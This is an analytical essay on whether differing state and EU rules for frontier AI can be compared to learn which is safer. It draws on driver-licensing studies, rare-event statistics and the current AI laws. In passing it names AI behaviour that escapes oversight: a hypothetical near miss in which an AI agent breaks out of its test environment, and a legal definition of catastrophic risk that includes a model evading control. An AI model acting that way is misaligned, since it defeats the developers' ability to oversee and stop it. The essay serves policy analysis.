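# Learning from differing AI rules when catastrophic failures are rare and irreversible

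## What does it mean to learn from differing rules, and what does it assume about failure?

Experimentalist governance is a way of making public rules when nobody yet knows which rule works best. Several jurisdictions pursue a common goal by different means, report what happened, compare their results and revise their rules. The idea comes mostly from research on regulation in the European Union. A similar but older American idea is that the states are laboratories. Both are relevant to current arguments over artificial intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, expects that policymakers will need to experiment with different approaches to AI before they find the right rules.

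Frontier AI is a difficult subject for such experiments because the failures that matter most may be rare, leave little data, and be irreversible. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that develop them, such as the makers of ChatGPT and Claude.

### The states as laboratories

The laboratory comparison goes back to a 1932 Supreme Court case. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice. Ernest Liebmann began selling it in Oklahoma City without one, and an established firm, the New State Ice Company, used the statute to try to put him out of business. According to a case summary by EBSCO, a publisher of library databases, the Court ruled for Liebmann six to two, holding that the licence requirement violated a constitutionally protected liberty.

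During the Depression, some businessmen wanted to extend such licences to any industry with too much capacity. Justice Louis Brandeis, in his dissent on the states as laboratories, wrote that nobody knew whether these businessmen were right and that the remedy might be worse than the disease. He saw that uncertainty as a reason to allow experiments, because science and invention had advanced by trial and error and social policy needed the same freedom. A federal system limits the harm from a failed trial, since one state can attempt something new "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states were already interested in Oklahoma's attempt. Brandeis noted in a footnote that Arkansas had passed a similar law in 1929 and that legislators in five more states had introduced bills to make ice a public utility.

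The phrase "laboratories of democracy" is still in use. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* uses it in calling on states to try out different AI rules, and cites their speed and closeness to local needs as advantages. But Brandeis's laboratories, unlike real ones, have no one whose job is to record the results. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has published the complaint that a state's policy "experiment" may have no testable hypothesis, data collection or analysis, and may remain law indefinitely.

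### From laboratories to a method

Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a political scientist at Amsterdam, describe a system that supplies the missing part. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it by four elements:

1. Central and local units, together with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and ways of measuring progress towards them.
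2. Local units have broad discretion to pursue those goals in their own way.
3. In return, they report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of units that used other means to the same ends.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in response to what the review finds.

*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) gives "good water status" as one example of a goal. The EU's institutions and its member states set such a goal jointly, and national authorities choose how to reach it. In return for that freedom, the authorities must submit reports and undergo peer review. The four elements are functions that no particular institution has to perform. A council of regulators, an agency or a conference could do the comparing.

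*Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) uses the Montreal Protocol as its main example. The protocol has been phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer since 1989. Its parties report every year how much of these chemicals they produce and trade, and they reassess the controls every four years with help from expert panels.

In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom makes a similar case for experiment, based on the study of fisheries, forests and irrigation. She argues that any rule change may fail, so a "polycentric" system, in which many authorities at different scales try rules in parallel, is safer than one authority experimenting on a whole region at once. De Burca and colleagues point out that the central authority virtually disappears in Ostrom's successful cases, whereas experimentalism gives it the ongoing job of pooling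 information and organising the comparison.

Sabel and Zeitlin claim that one advantage of their system is that participants can correct in the next round whatever went wrong in the last, which assumes that there will be a next round.

### Learner drivers

Graduated driver licensing in the United States is close to a best case for learning from differing rules, although nobody designed it as an experiment. A new driver first drives only under supervision, then alone with limits (typically no late-night driving and few or no teenage passengers), and finally without restriction. The problem it addressed was large and easy to see. In 2004 alone, 16-year-old drivers were in 957 fatal crashes, which killed 1,111 people.

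New Zealand introduced graduated licensing in 1987, and in 1996 Florida became the first American state to adopt it, according to Weast's *Teenagers*, a review for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Other states followed at different times and with different rules. *Strong graduated licensing laws maximize benefits* (IIHS, 2015) credits Georgia with the first passenger limit and Michigan with the first compulsory practice hours, both in 1997. By the end of 2004, 41 states had some version of the system.

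This patchwork was useful because a single state that changes its law can find out whether crashes fell afterwards, but not whether a night restriction should begin at ten, eleven or midnight. States also usually change several provisions at once, so a single state cannot easily tell which provision caused any change in crashes. Masten (2011), in *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, concluded that only an analysis of many states together could separate the provisions' effects.

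Chen, Baker and Li (2006), in *Graduated Driver Licensing Programs and Fatal Crashes of 16-Year-Old Drivers*, carried out an analysis of this type. Their unit was one state in one quarter of a year, and they had 1,480 such units, from 43 states between 1994 and 2004. For each unit they took the number of 16-year-old drivers in fatal crashes from a federal census, 8,953 drivers in all, and noted which of seven licensing provisions the state had in force. They threw out the four quarters before each change in the law, because teenagers might have hurried to get a licence under the old one, and the four quarters after it, because the new restrictions did not touch those who already had a licence. Then they fitted a model of roughly this form:

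ln(expected count) = ln(person-years) + state + season + year + β × programme

The state term accounts for fixed differences between states, such as weather, and the year term accounts for the national trend. After these adjustments, e^β is the ratio of the crash rate with a licensing programme to the rate without one.

That ratio was 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. The fall was 16 to 21 per cent for programmes that combined a waiting period of at least three months and a night restriction with 30 hours of supervised practice, a passenger limit, or both. Programmes with fewer than five of the seven provisions showed no significant fall. Chen and colleagues also ran the analysis on drivers in their twenties, whom the laws did not affect, and found ratios of 0.97 and 0.99, neither distinguishable from no change. Better roads or tougher policing would presumably have helped those drivers too, so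 this check rules out many other explanations for the fall.

A later study, *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh, Fields and colleagues, 2010), found that fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30 per cent lower under laws rated "good" than under those rated "poor". Strong limits on night driving and on carrying passengers were associated with lower rates, while extra hours of compulsory practice had no apparent effect of their own.

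Masten, Foss and Marshall studied all fifty states from 1986 to 2007 and found that stronger programmes were associated with a fatal crash rate 26 per cent lower at age 16 but 12 per cent higher at age 18 (abstract in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers*, 2011). For all drivers from 16 to 19 together, the difference was within the range of chance, so the laws may only have postponed some of the deaths. Weast reports that the most recent research finds no such increase among older teenagers. The dispute is fairly technical, but it concerns crashes that can be counted, so more data can help resolve it.

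Teenage deaths on American roads fell from 5,819 in 1996 to 2,899 in 2024. Licensing cannot be the only cause, since fatal crash rates also fell for adults, though less steeply.

States copied one another and corrected themselves, though unevenly. Williams, McCartt and Sims (2016), in *History and current status of state graduated driver licensing (GDL) laws*, counted 158 instances in which a state added or strengthened one of the main provisions, and found that all but seven states had upgraded their original law at least once. In 2012 the IIHS published a calculator that estimated what the strictest rules would achieve in each state (63 per cent fewer fatal teenage crashes in South Dakota, for example), but only four states made substantial upgrades over the next three years. Three of those four raised the number of practice hours, a provision for which McCartt and colleagues had found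 no separate effect on fatal crashes, though other research linked it to lower insurance losses.

### Five assumptions

The licensing case went well because five things were true of it. Brandeis and the experimentalists rely on much the same things, often without spelling them out:

1. Failures happen often enough to count.
2. Analysts can trace the failures to the rule.
3. The harm stays mostly where the rule applies.
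4. Lawmakers can correct the rule afterwards, in time for the correction to be worth having.
5. Other jurisdictions notice the results and copy what worked.

Learning from differing rules assumes that failures are frequent enough to reveal a difference. The study by Chen and colleagues had about six 16-year-old drivers in fatal crashes per state per quarter, which is a terrible toll but a relatively large amount of data for a statistician. Even so, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the overall estimate ran from a fall of 1 per cent to a fall of 20 per cent. With half as many crashes and the same estimate, the interval would have included no effect. Attributing the fall to the laws also required dozens of states, staggered start dates, and a comparison group of older drivers.

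Locality is easy to overlook because it held so well. A teenager with an Ohio licence mostly crashes in Ohio. The exception was Washington, D.C., which Chen and colleagues dropped because neighbouring states had too much influence on its crash figures. Ostrom (1999) sets the same condition for parallel experiments, which protect a region only if the systems in it are "relatively separable". If they are not, many small experiments become one large one, in which Ostrom warns that a single false assumption can lead to "a very large disaster".

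Rules, like harms, can spill across borders. In testimony to the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer argued that the ideal of states as laboratories fails when one or two large states in effect set the AI standard for the whole country. He is worried about the cost of strict rules, but the spillover also makes it hard to learn from them, because no unaffected state is left for comparison.

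Correcting a weak licensing law could not bring back the people who had died because of it. But a better law could protect the teenagers who turned 16 each year afterward, and the deaths never came close to disabling the state, so it could still learn from them.

Copying depends on somebody judging the results honestly. *Experimentation* (2018), a chapter on climate policy, criticises theories of polycentric governance for assuming that feedback will select the best institutions. In the Netherlands, officials and big companies easily captured a programme of experiments in sustainable energy and transport, from choosing what to test to judging the results. A count of fatal crashes is harder to manipulate than a judgment of that kind.

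### Where frontier AI differs

Copying rules looks like the smallest difficulty with AI. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws in the first half of the year. California's law on advanced models already requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents (Center Forward, 2026).

The other four assumptions are in doubt. A catastrophic failure here means an AI-related event with mass casualties, extreme damage or lasting loss of human control. One example would be a model helping a terrorist group make and release a deadly virus. There is no series of such events to count. A few companies supply much the same models to every state, so it is hard to credit or blame any one state's rule for what happens. A virus can spread beyond the state whose rule was too weak. A legislature that fixes its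 rule after such an event may act too late for the fix to help. The experimentalists have met a version of this problem before, since Sabel and Zeitlin count nuclear power among their American examples.

Regulators who lack outcome data, meaning records of the harm that a rule exists to prevent, must use other evidence. They may study near misses, which are events that could have led to a catastrophe by a known path but did not, whether or not they did some lesser harm. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment and engineers shut it down before it reached anything important, that would be a near miss. Regulators may also use evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do under chosen conditions. Before releasing a new model, a developer might ask it about growing dangerous viruses to see how much help it gives. Regulators may also track leading indicators, which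 are measurements that come before any harm and that people expect to predict it, such as the backlog of safety maintenance at a chemical plant or the number of uninvestigated security alerts at an AI company.

Driver training shows why all such stand-ins need care. Weast reports that training in skid control seems to increase the risk of a crash, particularly for young men, possibly because it makes them overconfident. Crash records revealed this. An examiner could easily test beginners on skid control, which seems a useful skill to teach them, but the test would not have revealed the added risk.

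## How long would it take for outcomes to show which rule is safer?

Crash records showed the trouble with skid training because crashes are common. When failures are rare, the record contains few or none, so the next step is to work out how much risk a record with no failures can rule out.

### What a blank record rules out

Surgeons face this question when an operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple formula for such cases. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore rule out a death rate of 5 per cent at that confidence level, but not 2 per cent.

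This "rule of three" takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If each year under an AI rule counts as one trial, ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 30 per cent. Eypasch and colleagues give the formula only for more than 30 trials, and solving the equation exactly for ten years lowers the limit to 26 per cent, or about one catastrophe every four years. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

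### One rule twice as dangerous as the other

Comparing the risks of two rules is harder than putting an upper limit on the risk of one. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent in a jurisdiction with Rule A and 0.5 per cent in a jurisdiction with Rule B. Halving the risk would be a large improvement, and we would hope to be able to detect it from experience.

A researcher who does not know the true risks counts catastrophes in both places. By the usual standards, the researcher accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real difference.

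If the rules were equally safe, each catastrophe would be as likely to strike one place as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With the true risks, two-thirds of the catastrophes would strike under Rule A. So the researcher needs enough tosses to tell a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time from a fair one. The standard formula for the number of tosses is:

N = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]²

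The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent error rate and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The numerator is 0.98 + 0.396 = 1.376. Dividing by one-sixth gives 8.26, and squaring gives about 68 catastrophes. The two places together average 0.015 catastrophes a year, so the wait is 68 / 0.015, or about 4,500 years.

An exact count gives a check on the formula. Among 68 catastrophes, the researcher would announce a difference if 43 or more happened under the same rule. If the rules were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. With the true risks, 43 or more would happen under Rule A about 77 per cent of the time, so 68 is, if anything, slightly too few.

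Fifty jurisdictions, 25 under each rule, would collect the same evidence 25 times as fast, which still means about 180 years. The size of the difference matters a great deal too, as these approximate figures show:

| Yearly risks | Catastrophes needed | Years with one place per rule | Years with 25 places per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.9% | 2,800 | 149,000 | 6,000 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 68 | 4,500 | 180 |
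| 1% and 0.1% | 9 | 800 | 33 |
| 10% and 5% | 68 | 450 | 18 |

Adding jurisdictions shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of catastrophes needed to tell the rules apart. A higher risk doesn't change that number either, as the last row shows. Fifty states would have to suffer 68 disasters between them to learn that Rule B is twice as safe, and by then the answer would hardly justify the harm. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the risks stay constant for centuries, that catastrophes are independent, and that each place struck recovers and continues under the same rule.

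A regulator might not need 95 per cent confidence to prefer one rule to another. If the two rules cost the same, even weak evidence that one is safer is a reason to choose it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1 per cent, under a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, under a risk of 1 per cent, so the ratio is 1.05. Someone who began with even odds on whether a rule carried the lower or the higher risk would end the decade 51 per cent confident that it carried the lower. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 from quiet years alone would take about 600 of them.

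Even this small gain disappears when the two places are compared and neither has had a catastrophe, which has an 86 per cent chance of happening over ten years. That record fits "A is safer" exactly as well as "B is safer". A single catastrophe in one place would move even odds to 2 to 1 against that place's rule being the safer one, which is some evidence, but few people would call it proof.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

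Engineers who write software for aircraft faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is far too few to estimate the failure rate well.

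The requirement is so strict because small risks add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a critical system with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment and found that one of its programs would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. It would take about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to appear.

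Redundancy is another way to lower the estimated failure rate. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. But the true rate of joint failure might be once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, if an AI developer has several layers of safeguards, multiplying their failure rates gives a very small number that means little unless the layers fail for unrelated reasons.

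Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end and asked what a perfect record should lead people to expect. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one-half. A system that has worked perfectly for ten years has an even chance of working for ten more and a 10 per cent chance of working for another ninety.

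Real observers do have prior opinions, and they should, because engineers know how they designed the system and how similar ones have performed. But Littlewood and Strigini found that when the target is very high, confidence that a system meets it has to come almost entirely from these opinions. In their example, testers who want a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, would essentially have to believe the system met the target before they began.

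A good record with similar products helps less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. The new product may also not be similar enough for the record to apply. Even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires a new run without failures. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so most of the evidence from a decade without catastrophic failures would concern models that nobody uses any more.

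### Self-driving cars

The best-known calculation of this type is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no worse. Showing that its rate was 20 per cent better, with 80 per cent power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

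At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other forms of testing, pilot studies, and regulation with scheduled reviews, so that the rules could change as people learned more.

Waymo, the successor to Google's project, published figures in September 2026 covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure works out to about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. But the company does not yet report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

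IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of roughly the first 50 million driverless miles, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. It could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. A count of failures is of little use without a measure of the activity that produced them, and frontier AI has no agreed measure comparable to miles driven.

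Kalra and Paddock were right about deaths, and right that the proof could not come before release. But the evidence on injuries became strong, for reasons that follow from their formulas. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. The cars also turned out to be about 80 per cent better than human drivers, rather than the 20 per cent assumed in the example, and a larger difference takes far fewer events to detect. The fleet could collect those events on public roads because testing can continue after a bad crash.

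Some safety engineers think the RAND calculation addresses the wrong question. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a system safety mailing list, argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. This correction is fair and follows the same Bayesian logic as Littlewood and Strigini. It also raises the question of where the earlier confidence came from. For frontier AI, it might come from precursors (events that complete part of a known path to an accident) or from tests that forecast rare model behaviour. Each needs its own evidence that it predicts the disaster.

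### Learning from a single event

All of these calculations count a catastrophe as a single data point, but people who investigate accidents learn much more from them than that they happened. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for organisations that have few events to learn from. They can experience a rare event more richly, by recording many aspects of it and letting people with different points of view interpret it. They can also simulate experience, by working through events that almost happened or might have happened.

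Investigating how a disaster happened can teach us more than counting disasters, which is a serious objection to the 4,500-year estimate. Suppose that thieves steal an AI model in the jurisdiction with Rule A and use it to cause a disaster. Counting that disaster only moves the odds that Rule A is the less safe rule from even to 2 to 1. But if investigators find that the thieves used a security gap that Rule B requires companies to close, the case against Rule A becomes much stronger without waiting for 67 more disasters, and other jurisdictions can close the gap the following week.

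A single failure is enough to refute the claim that such a failure is impossible. Butler and Finelli noticed a similar asymmetry in software experiments, which could disprove a reliability model but never confirm one for the most reliable systems. Investigators cannot tell from one failure how often it will recur, or how many other ways the rule could still allow a disaster. Rule B may have closed this gap but opened two others that nobody has found yet.

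Rare events are also hard to interpret. A bad theory of crashes tends to fail on some crashes when there are a thousand to explain, but several theories usually fit a single crash, and the people choosing among them may have reputations or budgets at stake. March and colleagues recognise that an organisation needs its members to agree on what happened and to be correct, and that its methods guarantee neither. People would learn the most from a full catastrophe, which is the event everybody is trying to avoid.

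### Disasters that leave no observers

The most extreme catastrophes would also leave nobody to investigate. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate how often such events occur. Their examples are natural events, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby supernovae.

In an invented example, 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 10 per cent chance of a giant impact over some period, and nine in ten impacts kill everyone on the planet. A hundred planets are hit, and everyone dies on 90 of them. Only ten of the 910 surviving planets have been hit, so astronomers who pooled the survivors' records would estimate the risk at about 1 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent.

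Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that people could never discover some catastrophes in their own past. But he denies that this biases estimates from the historical record the way survivorship bias does, as when an investor judges funds only by those still in business.

How much people can learn from a clean record depends on whether their survival counts as evidence. Suppose the inhabitants of one planet with a clean record wonder whether the risk was 10 per cent or 1 per cent. If they take their survival for granted, a clean record was 98.9 per cent likely under the high risk and 99.9 per cent likely under the low one, so they learn almost nothing from it. If they count their survival as evidence, the figures are 90 per cent and 99 per cent, and the clean record favours the low risk by 1.1 to 1, as it would for any other kind of accident. The second approach seems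 more natural, because a dangerous world was less likely to produce these particular survivors, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

Whether to count our own survival as evidence matters little to a regulator choosing between Rule A and Rule B. If every AI catastrophe killed everyone, people who took their survival for granted would get a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 from ten quiet years, and people who counted it as evidence would get 1.05.

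## Can a difference in outcomes be traced to a difference in AI rules?

Even if AI failures were as common as car crashes, so that counting enough of them didn't take centuries, a researcher would still have to show that one place did better than another because of its rule. That requires rules that really differ and places separate enough for each rule's effects to stay where it applies, and both are scarce in frontier AI.

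### How far the rules differ

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI: California (SB 53, September 2025), New York (the RAISE Act, December 2025) and Illinois (SB 315, July 2026). The European Union's AI Act applies to most of the same companies. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can meet the Act's requirements, and the European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code.

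The state laws are close to copies of one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single "core regulatory template". The same definition of catastrophic risk appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three define it as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The laws also share a definition of the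 incidents that developers must report.

The table compares the main provisions. The thresholds in its first row count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models; extra duties, as a rule, above 10²⁵ operations |
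| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Same | Same | Test the most advanced models, reduce their risks and secure them |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | The EU's AI Office can order evaluations; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
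| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The company decides most of what goes into it, so two companies that obey the same law can run quite different safety programmes. Companies may well differ from one another more than states do.

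The yearly audit is the largest difference among the state laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. The audit covers whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and how good its internal controls are, but nobody has to certify that the model is safe.

Europe's regime differs more from the others. The AI Office can commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Europe's fines can also be much larger. Under the limits reported in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

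New York's law used to differ more from California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes an amendment that adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Lawmakers had agreed to the governor's changes by December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Neither state's law was in force then, so lawmakers had no results from either law to consider. By contrast, states that copied one another's driver licensing laws could look at some crash figures first.

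### When a rule's effects leave the state

A researcher comparing places has to assume that the rule in one does not change the outcome in another. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. Vaccine trials can violate it. If vaccinating half a village stops the disease from spreading, the other half stays healthy too, and a simple comparison makes a good vaccine look useless.

One state's AI rules can affect outcomes in other states because companies do not build a separate model for each state. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Some duties are hard to limit to one state. A company has one set of model weights to protect from theft, so if an auditor in Illinois makes it fix a security weakness, people in Texas benefit too. New York's law covers any frontier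 model that operates even partly in the state. It is as if Georgia's limit on teenage passengers had applied to every 16-year-old in the country from the day Georgia passed it.

This argument is weaker for rules about products. A company can release a product later in Europe, or switch off a feature there, and researchers can then compare users who have it with users who don't. But the state laws mostly concern how a company assesses and manages risk before and after release, which is much harder to vary from state to state.

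Harm also crosses borders. Suppose two jurisdictions, Strict and Lax, have equal populations and one AI developer each. In a year, the developer in Lax causes 100 injuries and the developer in Strict causes 50, so Strict's rule is twice as good. If every injury happened in the jurisdiction of the developer that caused it, a researcher would need about 68 injuries to detect the difference, by the formula in the previous section.

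Now suppose that 40 per cent of the injuries each developer causes happen in the other jurisdiction. Lax records 60 injuries from its own developer and 20 from Strict's, for a total of 80. Strict records 30 from its own developer and 40 from Lax's, for a total of 70. More than half of the injuries in Strict's record come from a developer its rule doesn't cover, and a legislator there might reasonably wonder whether the rule is worth the trouble.

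| Share of injuries abroad | Recorded in Lax | Recorded in Strict | Injuries needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 68 |
| 20% | 90 | 60 | 190 |
| 40% | 80 | 70 | 1,760 |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | No number is enough |

If s is the share of injuries that occur abroad, the gap between the two records is 50 × (1 − 2s). The gap is zero when s is one-half, as expected if both developers sold equally in both places. If s is above one-half, the weaker rule would look safer.

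Counting injuries by the developer that caused them, instead of by where they happened, solves the problem in the example because each developer there obeys one rule. But real frontier developers are subject to California's, New York's, Illinois's and the EU's laws at the same time, so a failure by any of them counts against all four. Chen and colleagues could leave Washington, D.C., out of their licensing study, but an AI study that left out every place exposed to its neighbours would have no places left.

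The official incident figures will probably make it even harder to trace a difference in outcomes to a difference in rules. Each state is to publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. All three reports will anonymize and aggregate the data. A company may have to report a single incident to all three states, so a reader who adds up the reports could count it three times without knowing.

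### Bundles, dates and better records

Even without interference, a researcher would struggle to tell which part of a law had worked. New York and Illinois both set a shorter reporting deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations than California does, and unlike California, they require registration with fees. Illinois alone requires the audit, and it also requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. If New York did better than California, the deadline, the penalty and the registration requirement would be equally plausible explanations.

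To separate the effects of five provisions, a researcher needs at least six places with suitably different combinations of them, even if chance plays no part in the outcomes. The licensing researchers had 43 states in which to study seven provisions. Three states with nearly the same AI law allow at most two independent comparisons.

Because states changed their laws at different times, the licensing researchers could use states that had not yet changed theirs to estimate what would have happened anyway. Frontier AI has no such comparison states, because California's law began to affect the main developers everywhere in January 2026. By the time Illinois's audits start two years later, those developers will have replaced their models several times. A rise or fall in failures over that period might reflect stronger models, more users or better safeguards unrelated to any law.

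Places that adopt strict rules also differ from those that don't. Many of the leading developers are in California, and a state might pass an AI law because its residents already worry about the technology and are quick to report problems. Chen and colleagues could adjust for lasting differences between states because they had years of crash data from each state before its law changed, but nobody kept comparable figures on AI failures before 2026.

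A reporting law also changes the figures researchers would use to judge it. Police recorded fatal crashes whether or not a state had graduated licensing. But a duty to report AI incidents, with an auditor checking compliance, should produce more reported incidents even if the true number stays the same, so a simple count would make the state with the best reporting look the most dangerous.

Researchers could compare companies instead of states. Economists often compare firms just above a legal threshold with firms just below it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. There are too few frontier developers for this method to work well with the $500 million revenue threshold, because any one company's culture or bad luck could outweigh the effect of the law. Comparing companies that signed the European Code with those that refused has the same weakness, and the signers may well have signed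 because they were already more careful.

Investigators can sometimes trace a failure to a gap in a rule without comparing independent jurisdictions, as in the earlier example of thieves who steal a model through a security gap, but they need detailed information about the incident. A report under the California law must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. That will rarely be enough to tell which safeguard failed, let alone whether another state's rule would have prevented the failure. New York's new AI office can ask for more information after an incident, which may be one of the more useful differences between the laws.

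### Why states might not run good experiments

These obstacles would remain even if every legislature wanted to learn. Economists and legal scholars have long doubted that legislatures want to learn, or at least that they want to strongly enough.

Susan Rose-Ackerman made the best-known version of the argument in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A state that tries a new policy bears the cost if it fails, while every other state can copy it for free if it succeeds. Suppose a trial costs a state $10 million, has an even chance of working, and would be worth $3 million to each of the 50 states if it worked. The expected benefit to the country is $75 million, but only $1.5 million of that goes to the state that pays for the trial. Each state would rather wait for another to go first, and politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to take the risk.

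Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy re-examined this argument in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009). They took free-riding seriously but argued that its strength depends on the circumstances. Waiting to copy another state is less attractive because officials still have to find out what that state did and adapt it to their own, and because a state that moves first may gain something that later ones can't.

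The free-rider problem may apply more to measuring an AI law's effects than to passing the law. Many states have passed AI laws, so legislatures don't seem reluctant to act. A legislature can claim credit for a law as soon as the governor signs it, but a careful evaluation takes years, costs money, could embarrass the sponsors, and mostly helps other states.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, presents a mathematical model in which districts with different preferences choose whether to experiment and which policy to try. A district learns most from a neighbour whose policy is close to one it would want for itself, so everyone would gain if the districts tried fairly similar policies. But left alone, each district picks a policy that its neighbour won't want to copy. It does this to make the neighbour run its own experiment, and the results are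 then of little use to other districts.

The state frontier laws have instead converged, but without the benefit that convergence has in this model. In the model, each district's trial is a separate test of the policy, whereas three states that apply the same rule to the same companies provide only one test.

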